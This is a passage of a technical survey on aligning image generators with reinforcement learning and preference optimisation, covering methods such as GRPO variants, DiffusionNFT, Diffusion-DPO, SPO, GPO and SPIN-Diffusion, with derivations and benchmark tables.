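Here $z$ is fresh random noise, $\sigma_t$ sets its strength, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of the noise already in the image. The sampler removes slightly more of the old noise than usual, then adds new noise to make up for it. With small enough steps, the distribution of images at every noise level stays the same, so the unmodified generator still produces its usual range of pictures. Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution, and the KL penalty becomes a weighted squared difference between the velocities that the generator and the reference model predict.

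Liu and colleagues found that too little noise limited exploration and slowed learning, while too much ruined the images and reduced the reward to zero. They also generated training images in 10 steps instead of the 40 they used after training. The rougher images were still good enough to compare with one another.

DanceGRPO differs from Flow-GRPO in several ways. All the images in a group start from the same noise, because Xue and colleagues found that separate starting noise made video training unstable and led to reward hacking. They train on a random 60% of the steps. With several reward models, they calculate the advantages for each model separately and add them, so a scorer with a wider numerical range does not dominate. They leave out the KL penalty by default because it made little difference in their experiments. Liu and colleagues kept it because, when they trained on PickScore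 without it, the generator's outputs converged on a single style.

The basic loop has changed little since then. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a generic version with the same stages: generate a group of samples, score them, normalise the rewards and make a clipped update. The reward can come from any source. Adv-GRPO, for example, takes it from a critic trained alongside the generator.

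### Learning from better and worse samples

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the generator without using step probabilities. It uses ordinary flow-matching training, except that the generator learns from its own images, and the loss moves it towards the good ones and away from the bad ones.

An older copy of the generator produces a group of images for each prompt. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward, divides by a scaling factor, limits the result to the range from −1 to 1, and converts it to a number $r$ between 0 and 1. An image with the mean reward gets 0.5. With a scaling factor of 0.5, the four giraffe images would get 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.

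The program then adds noise to each image and calculates $v$, the velocity that ordinary training would use as the target. The loss is

$$r\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^- - v\|^2$$

where $v^+ = (1-\beta)v_{\text{old}} + \beta v_\theta$ and $v^- = (1+\beta)v_{\text{old}} - \beta v_\theta$. The older copy predicts $v_{\text{old}}$ and the generator in training predicts $v_\theta$. In this method, $\beta$ controls the size of the change and is not the weight of a KL penalty.

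The two terms look complicated, but for a single noisy image the loss is smallest when

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{\beta}\,(v - v_{\text{old}})$$

Training moves the prediction towards an image with $r=1$, away from an image with $r=0$ by the same amount, and leaves it unchanged for an image with average reward. The network cannot fit every image separately, so it learns the average of these shifts over all the images that could lie behind the same noisy input. Zheng and colleagues found that the generator collapsed when trained only on the good images, so the low-reward images are essential.

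This approach needs only the finished images and their scores, so the program does not have to store the intermediate steps that produced each one, and developers can use any sampler, including fast deterministic ones. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity.

DiffusionNFT is close to self-play because the generator learns by comparison with an older copy of itself, which is gradually updated towards the new weights. In Yuan and colleagues' self-play method, the older copy supplies only the losing images, and the winners come from a fixed set of good pictures. In DiffusionNFT, the older copy generates both, and an external reward separates winners from losers. This makes DiffusionNFT a form of RLHF when the reward comes from a learned model. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' method, it has no natural stopping point, because the generator can keep changing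 as long as some of its images score higher than others.

### Reported results

The table gives the main results for the methods with published figures on comparable tasks. The GenEval benchmark uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects in an image.

| Method | Base model | Training reward | Main result on that reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LAION aesthetic predictor | 7.4 on a scale of 1 to 10 |
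| DRaFT | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LAION aesthetic predictor | Over 200 times faster than DDPO |
| DanceGRPO | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS-v2.1 | 0.239 to 0.365 |
| DanceGRPO | FLUX | HPS-v2.1 | 0.304 to 0.372 |
| Flow-GRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.63 to 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Accuracy of text in images | 0.59 to 0.92 |
| Flow-GRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 21.72 to 23.31 |
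| DiffusionNFT | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.24 to 0.98 |

Clark and colleagues obtained the DDPO figure from DDPO's developers because the original paper's results came from a faulty implementation. They also report that DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as ReFL.

All of these gains are on the reward used in training, which is the weakest kind of evidence that people would prefer the images. The GenEval and text results are also not RLHF, because those rewards follow fixed rules. They show that the algorithms can optimise a clear target, but not how well they work with a scorer that is often wrong. The relevant result for Flow-GRPO is its PickScore gain of 1.59 points. On PickScore's scale, this means people should choose the new image about five times in six, but training against a scorer is likely to make its predictions less reliable.

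There is better evidence that Flow-GRPO's gains on composition are real. Liu and colleagues tested the GenEval-trained model on T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relationships. Its score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, although its texture score fell slightly. In another test, training on prompts with two to four objects raised accuracy on prompts with five or six from 0.13 to 0.48. What the generator learned about counting carried over to larger numbers, though it still failed about half the time.

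DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO started from the same model, but DiffusionNFT's score rose much more, from 0.24 to 0.98, largely because Zheng and colleagues turned off classifier-free guidance. Image generators normally use this technique, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Turning it off lowered the starting score, so much of the rise recovers what guidance already provided. The final scores are a better comparison, and DiffusionNFT leads by 0.98 to 0.95 without guidance. It also took about 1,000 training steps, compared with more than 5,000 for Flow-GRPO.

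Xue and colleagues compared four methods on Stable Diffusion, using HPS-v2.1 as the reward. DanceGRPO scored 0.365, ReFL 0.357, DDPO 0.297 and an online version of DPO 0.241, against 0.239 for the original model. DanceGRPO clearly beat DDPO but only narrowly beat ReFL, so its main advantage over gradient-based methods may be that it also works with rewards that have no gradient. Online DPO barely improved on the original model, which may reflect how Xue and colleagues set it up.

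In the FLUX experiment, training on HPS-v2.1 alone raised that score but lowered GenEval from 0.659 to 0.561, so the images matched their prompts less closely in ways that HPS-v2.1 did not penalise. Adding the CLIP score as a second reward raised GenEval to 0.687, but HPS-v2.1 rose less than when it was the only reward. In a human evaluation on 240 prompts, artists consistently preferred images from the tuned FLUX model to those from the original.

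### A laboratory recipe from 2026

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) applies these ideas to an image generator with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at a time. Unlike a diffusion model, it produces an image as a sequence of discrete visual tokens, much as a language model produces text, and a decoder turns the tokens into pixels. Each token is sampled with a known probability, so GRPO applies directly and the sampler needs no added noise.

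A vision-language model scores each image on technical quality and on six aspects of prompt alignment, including counting, relations, actions and written text. Alignment makes up 70% of the reward and quality 30%. Using a general model with written instructions is a looser form of RLHF than training a scorer on human comparisons, because the scoring standards come partly from the instructions.

In each round, the generator produces 32 images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,536 in total. NVIDIA's researchers found that smaller groups gave noisy averages and often failed to improve the reward. They split the images into two batches, make one update with each, and discard them, so the training data stay close to on-policy. Training lasts 200 rounds and uses no KL penalty.

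The recipe also discards a prompt's group of images unless the best and worst alignment scores differ by at least 2 points on a scale of 0 to 10. This removes prompts that the generator always handles well or always fails on, which provide little information. The program generates and scores images for new prompts until it has 48 usable groups. The filter also protects against the problem with the standard deviation, since it stops tiny differences in the judge's alignment scores from turning into large advantages. However, it ignores the quality score, so it rejects a group of equally faithful images even if some look much better.

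The average reward eventually levelled off and fewer groups passed the filter. The researchers took this as a sign that the generator had learned most of what it could from the prompts. They then began a second stage with the same reward but longer, harder prompts and a wider range of image shapes. They describe this as part of self-improvement, but a separate model still scores the images, so this is not self-play in which the generator scores its own work.

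It is hard to tell how much the reinforcement learning contributed, because the main benchmark results cover the finished generator, alone and with two sets of planning and checking tools, but not the generator before this stage. On its own, the finished generator scores 80.97% on GenEval, well below the 95% that Flow-GRPO reached with a much older base model. However, Flow-GRPO trained on prompts from GenEval's templates and used GenEval's detector as the reward, while NVIDIA used a broad mix of prompts and a different judge.

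## Direct preference optimisation for image generators

RLHF generates and scores new images throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model and, in its original form, no new images. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* and showed that labelled pairs can train a generator directly, with almost the same loss used to fit a reward model.

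### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, $p^* = p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z(c)$. RLHF starts with a reward $r$ and looks for the generator $p^*$. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

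The last term is a problem, because calculating $Z(c)$ means adding up a value for every image the reference model could produce. But $Z(c)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. For a winning image $x^w$ and a losing image $x^l$, the constant cancels:

$$r(x^w,c) - r(x^l,c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p^*(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}$$

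The sigmoid of this difference is the probability that a person chooses $x^w$. The final step replaces the unknown $p^*$ with the generator in training, $p_\theta$, and fits it by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)$$

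The earlier example with two possible images illustrates this. The reference model produced image A 10% of the time and B 90%, A scored two points higher, and with $\beta = 1$ the best generator produced A 45% of the time. The log-ratio is $\log(0.45/0.10) = 1.5$ for A and $\log(0.55/0.90) = -0.5$ for B. These differ by 2, which is A's lead in reward. Anyone with both generators could therefore recover the reward difference, so Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta \log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ an implicit reward. They also prove that DPO can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

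Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight that depends on how well the generator already ranks the pair. The weight is one half at the start, when the generator and the reference model are identical. It approaches 1 as the implicit reward favours the loser more strongly, and 0 as it favours the winner more strongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate when they removed this weighting.

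### From probabilities to denoising errors

The loss needs the probability of a finished output, which a language model can calculate but a diffusion model in practice cannot. Wallace and colleagues found a way around this in 2023 with a method called Diffusion-DPO. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) sets out the three steps:

1. The loss uses the probability of a whole path from noise to image, averaged over the paths that could have produced that image. A path's probability is the product of its step probabilities, which are easy to calculate.
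2. The average moves outside the logarithm and sigmoid. Because the function $-\log \text{sigmoid}$ is convex, the result is never smaller than the original loss, so training can minimise this upper bound using one random step at a time.
3. Sampling the paths that lead to a given image is still infeasible. Diffusion-DPO replaces them with noisy copies of the image, made by adding noise as in ordinary training.

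The comparison of step probabilities then reduces to a comparison of squared errors. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, write the loss as

$$L = -\log \text{sigmoid}\big(-\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big), \qquad s = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the image, and $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the generator's and the reference model's predictions of that noise. The value $s$ is negative when the generator denoises an image better than the reference model. The method uses a lower denoising error in place of a higher probability.

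The following table uses invented errors for one pair. The reference model's error is 0.30 on the winner and 0.25 on the loser, and $\beta$ is 50.

| State of the generator | Error on winner | Error on loser | $s_w - s_l$ | Loss | Weight of next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Better on winner, worse on loser | 0.28 | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
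| Worse on winner, better on loser | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Worse on both, especially the loser | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In every row, the next update pushes the error on the winner down and the error on the loser up. The second and fourth rows have the same loss, although in the fourth the generator has become worse at denoising both images. The loss depends only on the gap, so a falling loss does not guarantee that the generator has improved at producing images like the winner.

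In each update, the two models each process two noisy images once. Training never runs the sampler, whereas RLHF must run it for every training image.

### Early results on SDXL

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on about 851,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. They compared the tuned model with the original and with a larger SDXL pipeline, in which a second model refines the image. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2025) report in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that the tuned model, without the refiner, did significantly better than both on visual appeal and prompt alignment.

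Later tests by another group support the claim about prompt alignment. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested the public Diffusion-DPO model on GenEval. The overall score rose from 53.4% to 59.6%, mostly because the model more often gave each object the right colour (17.8% to 29.5%) and drew two requested objects together (71.2% to 80.8%). GenEval's detector was not trained on human preferences, so this gain is better evidence than a gain on PickScore.

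Wallace and colleagues also replaced the human labels with labels from an AI model and got comparable results. AI labels are much cheaper, but the training is only as reliable as the model that supplies them. They also bring a learned scoring model back into a method designed to avoid one. However, the generator never optimises the score directly, because training uses only which image scored higher.

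### The problem with other models' images

The main weakness of Diffusion-DPO is that its data is off-policy, meaning the images came from models other than the one being trained. If a generator often draws hands with six fingers but the losing images mostly have blurred faces, training does little to fix the hands. This mismatch should be smaller for SDXL than for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because a test version of SDXL made some of the images in Pick-a-Pic, the training dataset.

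The data also age quickly. Chen and colleagues put the cost of collecting Pick-a-Pic at \$50,000, and point out that old images lose value as newer generators produce better ones. Annotators can update old text by editing it, but images are much harder to edit. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) describes DPO as limited by the coverage of its data. DPO can learn only from comparisons already collected, while online methods can explore images outside the generator's initial range.

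### Fresh pairs from the current generator

One solution is to have people label the generator's own images. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called D3PO. Like DDPO, it treats denoising as a series of decisions. The generator makes several images for a prompt, a person picks the better ones, and the program applies the DPO loss to the probabilities of the denoising steps that produced the images. D3PO uses the actual steps, whereas Diffusion-DPO has to approximate them by adding noise to finished images.

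Memory was the main obstacle. Yang and colleagues estimate that training on a whole denoising path would take more than 100 gigabytes, so D3PO trains on each step separately. This assumes that if one picture beats another, every step that produced it was also better. Some of the steps that produced a winning picture may still have been bad, and D3PO reinforces those too.

In the largest D3PO experiment, the generator made two images for each of 4,000 prompts in each of 10 rounds, and 16 people compared them. Other evaluators then judged which of four models' images best matched each of 300 prompts. They chose D3PO 55.7% of the time, compared with 18.7% for a reward-weighted method and 14.7% for the original model. D3PO also increased the share of well-formed hands, which no automatic method could judge well at the time. But each round needs new human labels, which makes the method expensive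 for general use.

Online DPO replaces human labellers with a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual procedure for language models, which also works for images. The current generator produces several outputs for each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring output becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. A DPO update then trains the generator on this pair, and the process repeats with new outputs. According to *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (2025), the labels can also come from a language model or from the generator itself, as in the self-rewarding method of He et al.

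When DPO trains on fresh samples labelled by a reward model, much of the practical difference between it and RLHF disappears. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes DPO as offline and pairwise, and GRPO as online and group-based. Online DPO trains on fresh images, as GRPO does, but it pairs only the best and worst images from each group and ignores how far apart their scores are.

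Results with fresh pairs have been mixed. Yang and colleagues tested D3PO with automatic labels based on file size and on the LAION aesthetic predictor, and it nearly matched DDPO and DPOK, which used the scores directly. Liang, Yuan and colleagues used PickScore as the judge and found a larger gap. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, D3PO raised PickScore from 20.53 to 20.76, while DDPO reached 21.06. On ImageReward, which neither method trained on, D3PO barely improved on the original model. Xue and colleagues' online DPO run also hardly raised its training reward. Fresh samples alone do not seem to make DPO competitive with policy gradients on these older models.

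### Comparing images at each denoising step

Liang, Yuan and colleagues identified another problem with the labels. A person may prefer a picture because it has the right animals in the right places, even if the other has better fur and lighting. Diffusion-DPO and D3PO apply that preference to every denoising step, including the late ones that mostly affect detail, so the generator can learn to produce the worse fur and lighting.

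Their method, step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), makes a new comparison at each step:

1. From one noisy image, the generator samples four slightly cleaner versions.
2. A scorer picks the best and the worst, which become the pair for the DPO loss.
3. The program continues from one of the four, chosen at random.

Both images in a pair come from the same noisy image, so they have nearly the same layout and differ mainly in detail. When Liang, Yuan and colleagues always continued from the winner instead of choosing at random, PickScore fell to 17.87, well below the untrained model's 20.53.

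SPO needs a model that can score unfinished images. Liang, Yuan and colleagues made one by fine-tuning PickScore on noisy versions of Pick-a-Pic images and giving it the step number as an input. Using the ordinary PickScore, which was trained only on finished images, made the generator worse than it had been before training. SPO therefore depends on a learned reward model, even though it uses the DPO loss.

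The table compares the methods on SDXL. The first four scores come from learned scorers on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Model | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 21.95 | 26.95 | 0.538 | 5.95 | 53.4% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.64 | 29.31 | 0.944 | 6.02 | 59.6% |
| SPO | 23.06 | 31.80 | 1.080 | 6.36 | 55.2% |

SPO leads on all four learned scorers, but its lead on PickScore means little because SPO's scorer started out as PickScore. On GenEval, SPO loses most of the gain from Diffusion-DPO. This is to be expected, because SPO compares images with the same layout and so has little opportunity to learn which objects belong in a picture.

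Ten people also compared images from the two models on 300 prompts. They preferred SPO's images 58.3% of the time for visual appeal and 52.8% of the time overall. The overall result is close to an even split, so the evidence is stronger for better-looking images than for a general improvement.

SPO leaves out the noisiest quarter of the denoising process because including it lowered every score. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that the scorer caused the drop. Its method, LPO, builds the scorer from a diffusion model, which is already trained to process noisy images. LPO can train on almost the whole process, and the noisiest steps turned out to be important. It also skips pairs whose scores are too close together.

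Liang, Yuan and colleagues report that SPO does not work with flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX because their samplers are deterministic. Flow-GRPO, published a year later, adds noise to the sampling, which should in principle remove this obstacle.

### Replacing pairs with groups

A pair records which image won but not by how much. Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by generating four images per prompt and scoring them with ImageReward. DPO learned fastest and reached the best result when they used only the pair with the largest difference in score. It improved slowly with the closest pairs, and using all six pairs gave a result in between. The DPO loss treats every label alike, even when two images are almost equally good and the label may reflect little more than noise.

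Their alternative, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), uses every image in a group and takes the size of the differences into account. They first add up the DPO comparisons for all pairs in a group of $G$ images, which gives each image a weight based on its rank. They then replace that weight with $A_i$, the same advantage that GRPO uses:

$$L_{\text{GPO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, s_i$$

As before, $s_i$ is the generator's denoising error minus the reference model's. Chen and colleagues give an example with one good image and three poor ones. The images' scores determine the weights below.

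| Image | Score | Weight by rank | Weight in GPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 3 | 1.73 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | −0.50 |
| C | 0.07 | −1 | −0.59 |
| D | 0.05 | −3 | −0.64 |

Ranking treats B as a good image and pushes the generator away from D as strongly as towards A. GPO treats B, C and D almost equally, which matches their scores. A group can replace a pair because the weights add up to zero, so the unknown constant $Z(c)$ still cancels.

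GPO's simpler loss matches the combined pairwise loss only at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight. After that, DPO would give less weight to images the generator already ranks correctly, but GPO does not. The reference model's error also has no effect on the gradient, because it does not change with the generator, so nothing in the loss as written keeps the generator close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues' result with language models suggests that removing the weighting can be risky. Chen and colleagues may avoid the problem partly by using a very low learning rate.

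In experiments with 32 images per group, GPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by about 20 percentage points on counting and on text rendering. An object detector and a text reader supplied the training scores, and the evaluation used the same kinds of tool, so these gains are weak evidence about human preference. GPO also improved counting in Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but not its text rendering. Wan2.1 initially rendered text so poorly that its samples contained few good examples to learn from.

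Chen and colleagues call GPO self-improvement because the generator makes all the training images, although the judgement of them still comes from outside the generator. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the same approach and presents it as a way to get the benefits of GRPO without a random sampler, so a fast deterministic sampler can produce the training images.

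### DPO and GRPO compared directly

In most comparisons of DPO and RLHF, the two methods also differ in other ways, such as training images, label source and compute. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) controls these more carefully. The researchers trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens, so both methods could use exact probabilities. The results may not carry over to diffusion models, where DPO relies on approximations.

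DPO and GRPO used the same 5,600 prompts, the same reward models and four images per prompt. For DPO, the original model generated all the images in advance, and the best and worst of each four became a pair. GRPO generated new images during training. With HPS as the reward, total training time was 2.99 hours for DPO and 2.92 hours for GRPO.

The training prompts came from T2I-CompBench, which has long descriptions of complex scenes, so scores on its test prompts measure in-domain performance. GenEval uses short prompts that begin "a photo of", so its scores measure how well the training carried over to other kinds of prompt.

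| Reward used in training | T2I-CompBench: DPO | T2I-CompBench: GRPO | GenEval: DPO | GenEval: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| ImageReward | 55.67 | 49.76 | 77.67 | 79.26 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.91 | 48.01 | 80.03 | 80.99 |
| T2I-CompBench's own metrics | 57.81 | 50.01 | 78.86 | 79.44 |

DPO did better than GRPO on the in-domain prompts with every reward model. Tong and colleagues put its average lead at 11.53%, which must be relative, because the largest gap is 7.8 points. GRPO did better on GenEval, by an average of 1.14% according to their calculation. DPO slightly lowered the model's GenEval score when the reward model was HPS or ImageReward. The counting score fell most, and with ImageReward it dropped from 54.4 to 43.4 under DPO, while GRPO raised it to 62.5.

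The in-domain result is more convincing than the GenEval result. GRPO's lead on GenEval is small for a benchmark of 553 prompts, and it disappeared when Tong and colleagues tripled the number of training prompts. With HPS as the reward, DPO then scored 79.25 and GRPO 78.21. DPO's weakness on unfamiliar prompts may therefore come partly from training on too narrow a set of prompts.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether fresh images help DPO. After each round, the updated model generated new images for the next set of pairs and became the reference model. Three extra rounds raised the T2I-CompBench score from 53.90 to 55.28, with most of the gain in the first. The GenEval score peaked at 78.16 after two rounds and then fell to 77.45. Choosing each pair from eight images per prompt instead of fewer improved both scores, but choosing from sixteen reduced the GenEval score to 75.30.

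*Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an image generator trained with both DPO and GRPO. Its developers used DPO on a broad range of prompts and GRPO on a small set that asks for written text in Chinese or English, such as posters and product labels. Diffusion models are known to have trouble producing legible text, so the developers reserved GRPO's more compute-intensive sampling for the prompts where the generator most needed training on its own mistakes.

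## Self-play against an earlier copy of the generator

DPO needs two images for every prompt, with one labelled as worse. Many datasets, especially of custom content, have only one image per prompt. SPIN-Diffusion, which Yuan and colleagues adapted from a method for language models, needs only that image. The generator generates a second image from each prompt, and training treats it as the worse one.

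### One round of training

A round starts with a set of prompts, each paired with a good image, and $p_k$, a frozen copy of the generator from the end of the previous round. Yuan and colleagues describe the training as a game. The main player tries to distinguish images in the set from images that $p_k$ generated, and the opponent tries to generate images that the main player mistakes for images from the set.

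The main player is a test function $f$ that gives each image a number. Fitting it means minimising the average of

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\big(f(x,c) - f(x',c)\big)$$

where $x$ comes from the set and $x'$ from $p_k$, both for prompt $c$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss that developers use to fit a reward model, with the image from the set always recorded as the winner.

The opponent for the next round should score as highly as possible on this test without moving too far from $p_k$. It therefore maximises

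$$\mathbb{E}[f(x,c)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_k)$$

This has the same form as the RLHF objective, so its exact solution is $p_{k+1} = p_k\,e^{f/\beta}/Z(c)$.

So far the game seems to need two networks that train in turn, like the generator and discriminator of a generative adversarial network. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by considering only tests of the form

$$f(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_k(x \mid c)}$$

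where $p_\theta$ is a generator. Putting this into the exact solution makes $p_k$ cancel, which leaves $p_{k+1} = p_\theta$. The network that best tells the two kinds of image apart is therefore also the ideal opponent for the next round, and one training run produces both. Its loss for a pair of images is

$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_k(x \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x' \mid c)}{p_k(x' \mid c)}\right)$$

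SPIN-Diffusion uses the DPO loss with the generator's own image as the loser. DPO normally keeps the original generator as the reference model throughout, but SPIN-Diffusion replaces it with a newer copy every round. The KL penalty therefore limits how far the generator moves within each round but not its total movement over several rounds.

Yuan and colleagues make this loss practical in much the same way as Diffusion-DPO. They compare whole paths from noise to image, reduce the comparison to two neighbouring steps at a time, and replace the sampler's path with noisy copies of the finished image. With these changes the loss becomes

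$$L = -\log \text{sigmoid}\big(-\beta\,(s_{\text{set}} - s_{\text{gen}})\big)$$

where $s$ is the new generator's denoising error on an image minus the previous copy's error. This is the Diffusion-DPO loss, so code written for DPO needs only a different source of losing images and a reference model that changes each round.

### Matching and pushing

The gradient of this loss has two parts:

$$\nabla L = \beta w \Big(\underbrace{\nabla\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2}_{\text{matching}} \;-\; \underbrace{\nabla\|\epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t)\|^2}_{\text{pushing}}\Big), \qquad w = \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta(s_{\text{set}} - s_{\text{gen}})\big)$$

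The matching term lowers the error on images from the set, as supervised fine-tuning does. The pushing term raises the error on images from the previous copy, which makes the generator less likely to produce them. The weight $w$ works as in DPO, but returns to one half at the start of each round.

In the version of the loss that uses the sampler's actual paths, the previous copy generated those paths, so it predicts each step correctly apart from any random noise the sampler added. The pushing term therefore depends only on how far the new generator's predictions are from the previous copy's. The two models are identical at the start of a round, so this distance and its gradient are both zero, and the first update is pure supervised fine-tuning. Once that update has moved the generator, the pushing term drives it further from its old predictions on its old images. The practical version may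 not behave exactly this way, because it uses noisy copies of finished images.

As with DPO, a falling loss does not guarantee that the generator has improved on the target images.

### Where the loop stops

Suppose a prompt has only two possible images. Image A makes up 80% of the set, but the generator produces it only 20% of the time. If the program draws one image from each source, A is the winner and B the loser in 64% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 4%. The remaining pairs contain identical images and provide no information. The best test therefore gives A a lead of $\log(64/4) = 2.77$ over B, and the new generator multiplies the odds of A by $e^{2.77/\beta}$.

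| Round | Share of A with $\beta = 2$ | Share of A with $\beta = 1$ | Share of A with $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 74% | 80% | 98% |

With $\beta = 2$, A's share approaches 80% but never passes it. With $\beta = 1$, it reaches 80% in one round. With $\beta = 0.5$, the first round takes it past 80%. A is then more common among the losers than among the winners, so the next round pushes the generator back. RLHF has no such reversal, so if the reward model scored A higher than B, a weak KL penalty would let the generator produce A almost every time.

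With more than two images and a network that can fit the test perfectly, the rule for each round is

$$p_{k+1} \propto p_k^{\,1-1/\beta}\; p_{\text{set}}^{\,1/\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{set}}$ is the distribution of images in the set. If $p_k$ already equals it, the formula leaves the generator unchanged.

Yuan and colleagues prove two theorems about the version of the loss that compares two neighbouring steps. The first states that if supervised fine-tuning could still improve the generator, then for some choice of $\beta$ the next round of self-play will change it, so training does not stop there. The proof uses a very small $\beta$, which makes the loss almost linear. A model with a lower supervised error then also has a lower self-play loss, and the pushing term can only lower it further.

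The second theorem states that the loop stops when the generator's images have the same distribution as the set. The two sources are then interchangeable, so any new model that produces a gap of $z$ on some pairs must produce a gap of $-z$ equally often. Because the loss is convex, the average loss at $z$ and $-z$ is at least the loss at zero. With $z = 1$, for example, the average is 0.81, compared with 0.69 at zero. The unchanged generator has a gap of zero on every pair, so no other model can have a lower average loss.

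These results identify a stopping point but do not prove that the loop reaches it, and the last column of the table shows that a poor choice of $\beta$ can make the loop cycle forever. They also assume that the network can represent the distribution of the set. That distribution is also the ideal solution of supervised fine-tuning, so the results do not show that self-play ends up anywhere better. Any advantage must come from how the two methods behave with limited data and imperfect networks, which only experiments can show.

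The target images therefore limit how good the generator can become, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method "cannot, in principle, exceed the performance of the underlying data distribution". Because SPIN-Diffusion trains the generator to match these images rather than to maximise a fixed reward model, there is no fixed set of scoring errors to exploit. Its test changes every round and stops favouring a feature once that feature is as common in the generator's images as in the target set. However, if the target images have too much saturated colour, the generator will learn to copy it.

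### Results on Pick-a-Pic

Yuan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for three rounds on the winning images from Pick-a-Pic. They compared the result with supervised fine-tuning on the same images, the public Diffusion-DPO model, and a DPO model they trained themselves. The table gives average scores on 500 test prompts.

| Model | HPS | LAION aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | Average of the four |
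|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.2699 | 5.77 | 0.816 | 21.20 | 7.01 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2749 | 5.95 | 1.105 | 21.45 | 7.19 |
| Diffusion-DPO, public model | 0.2724 | 5.86 | 0.963 | 21.59 | 7.17 |
| Diffusion-DPO, retrained | 0.2753 | 5.89 | 1.050 | 21.89 | 7.28 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 0.2728 | 6.12 | 1.013 | 21.67 | 7.27 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 0.2751 | 6.24 | 1.109 | 21.96 | 7.40 |
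| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 0.2759 | 6.25 | 1.124 | 22.00 | 7.41 |

The third round has the best score in every column. The large gain in PickScore over supervised fine-tuning is the most informative result, because both methods used the same target images. The pushing term, the updated opponent or both seem to have helped.

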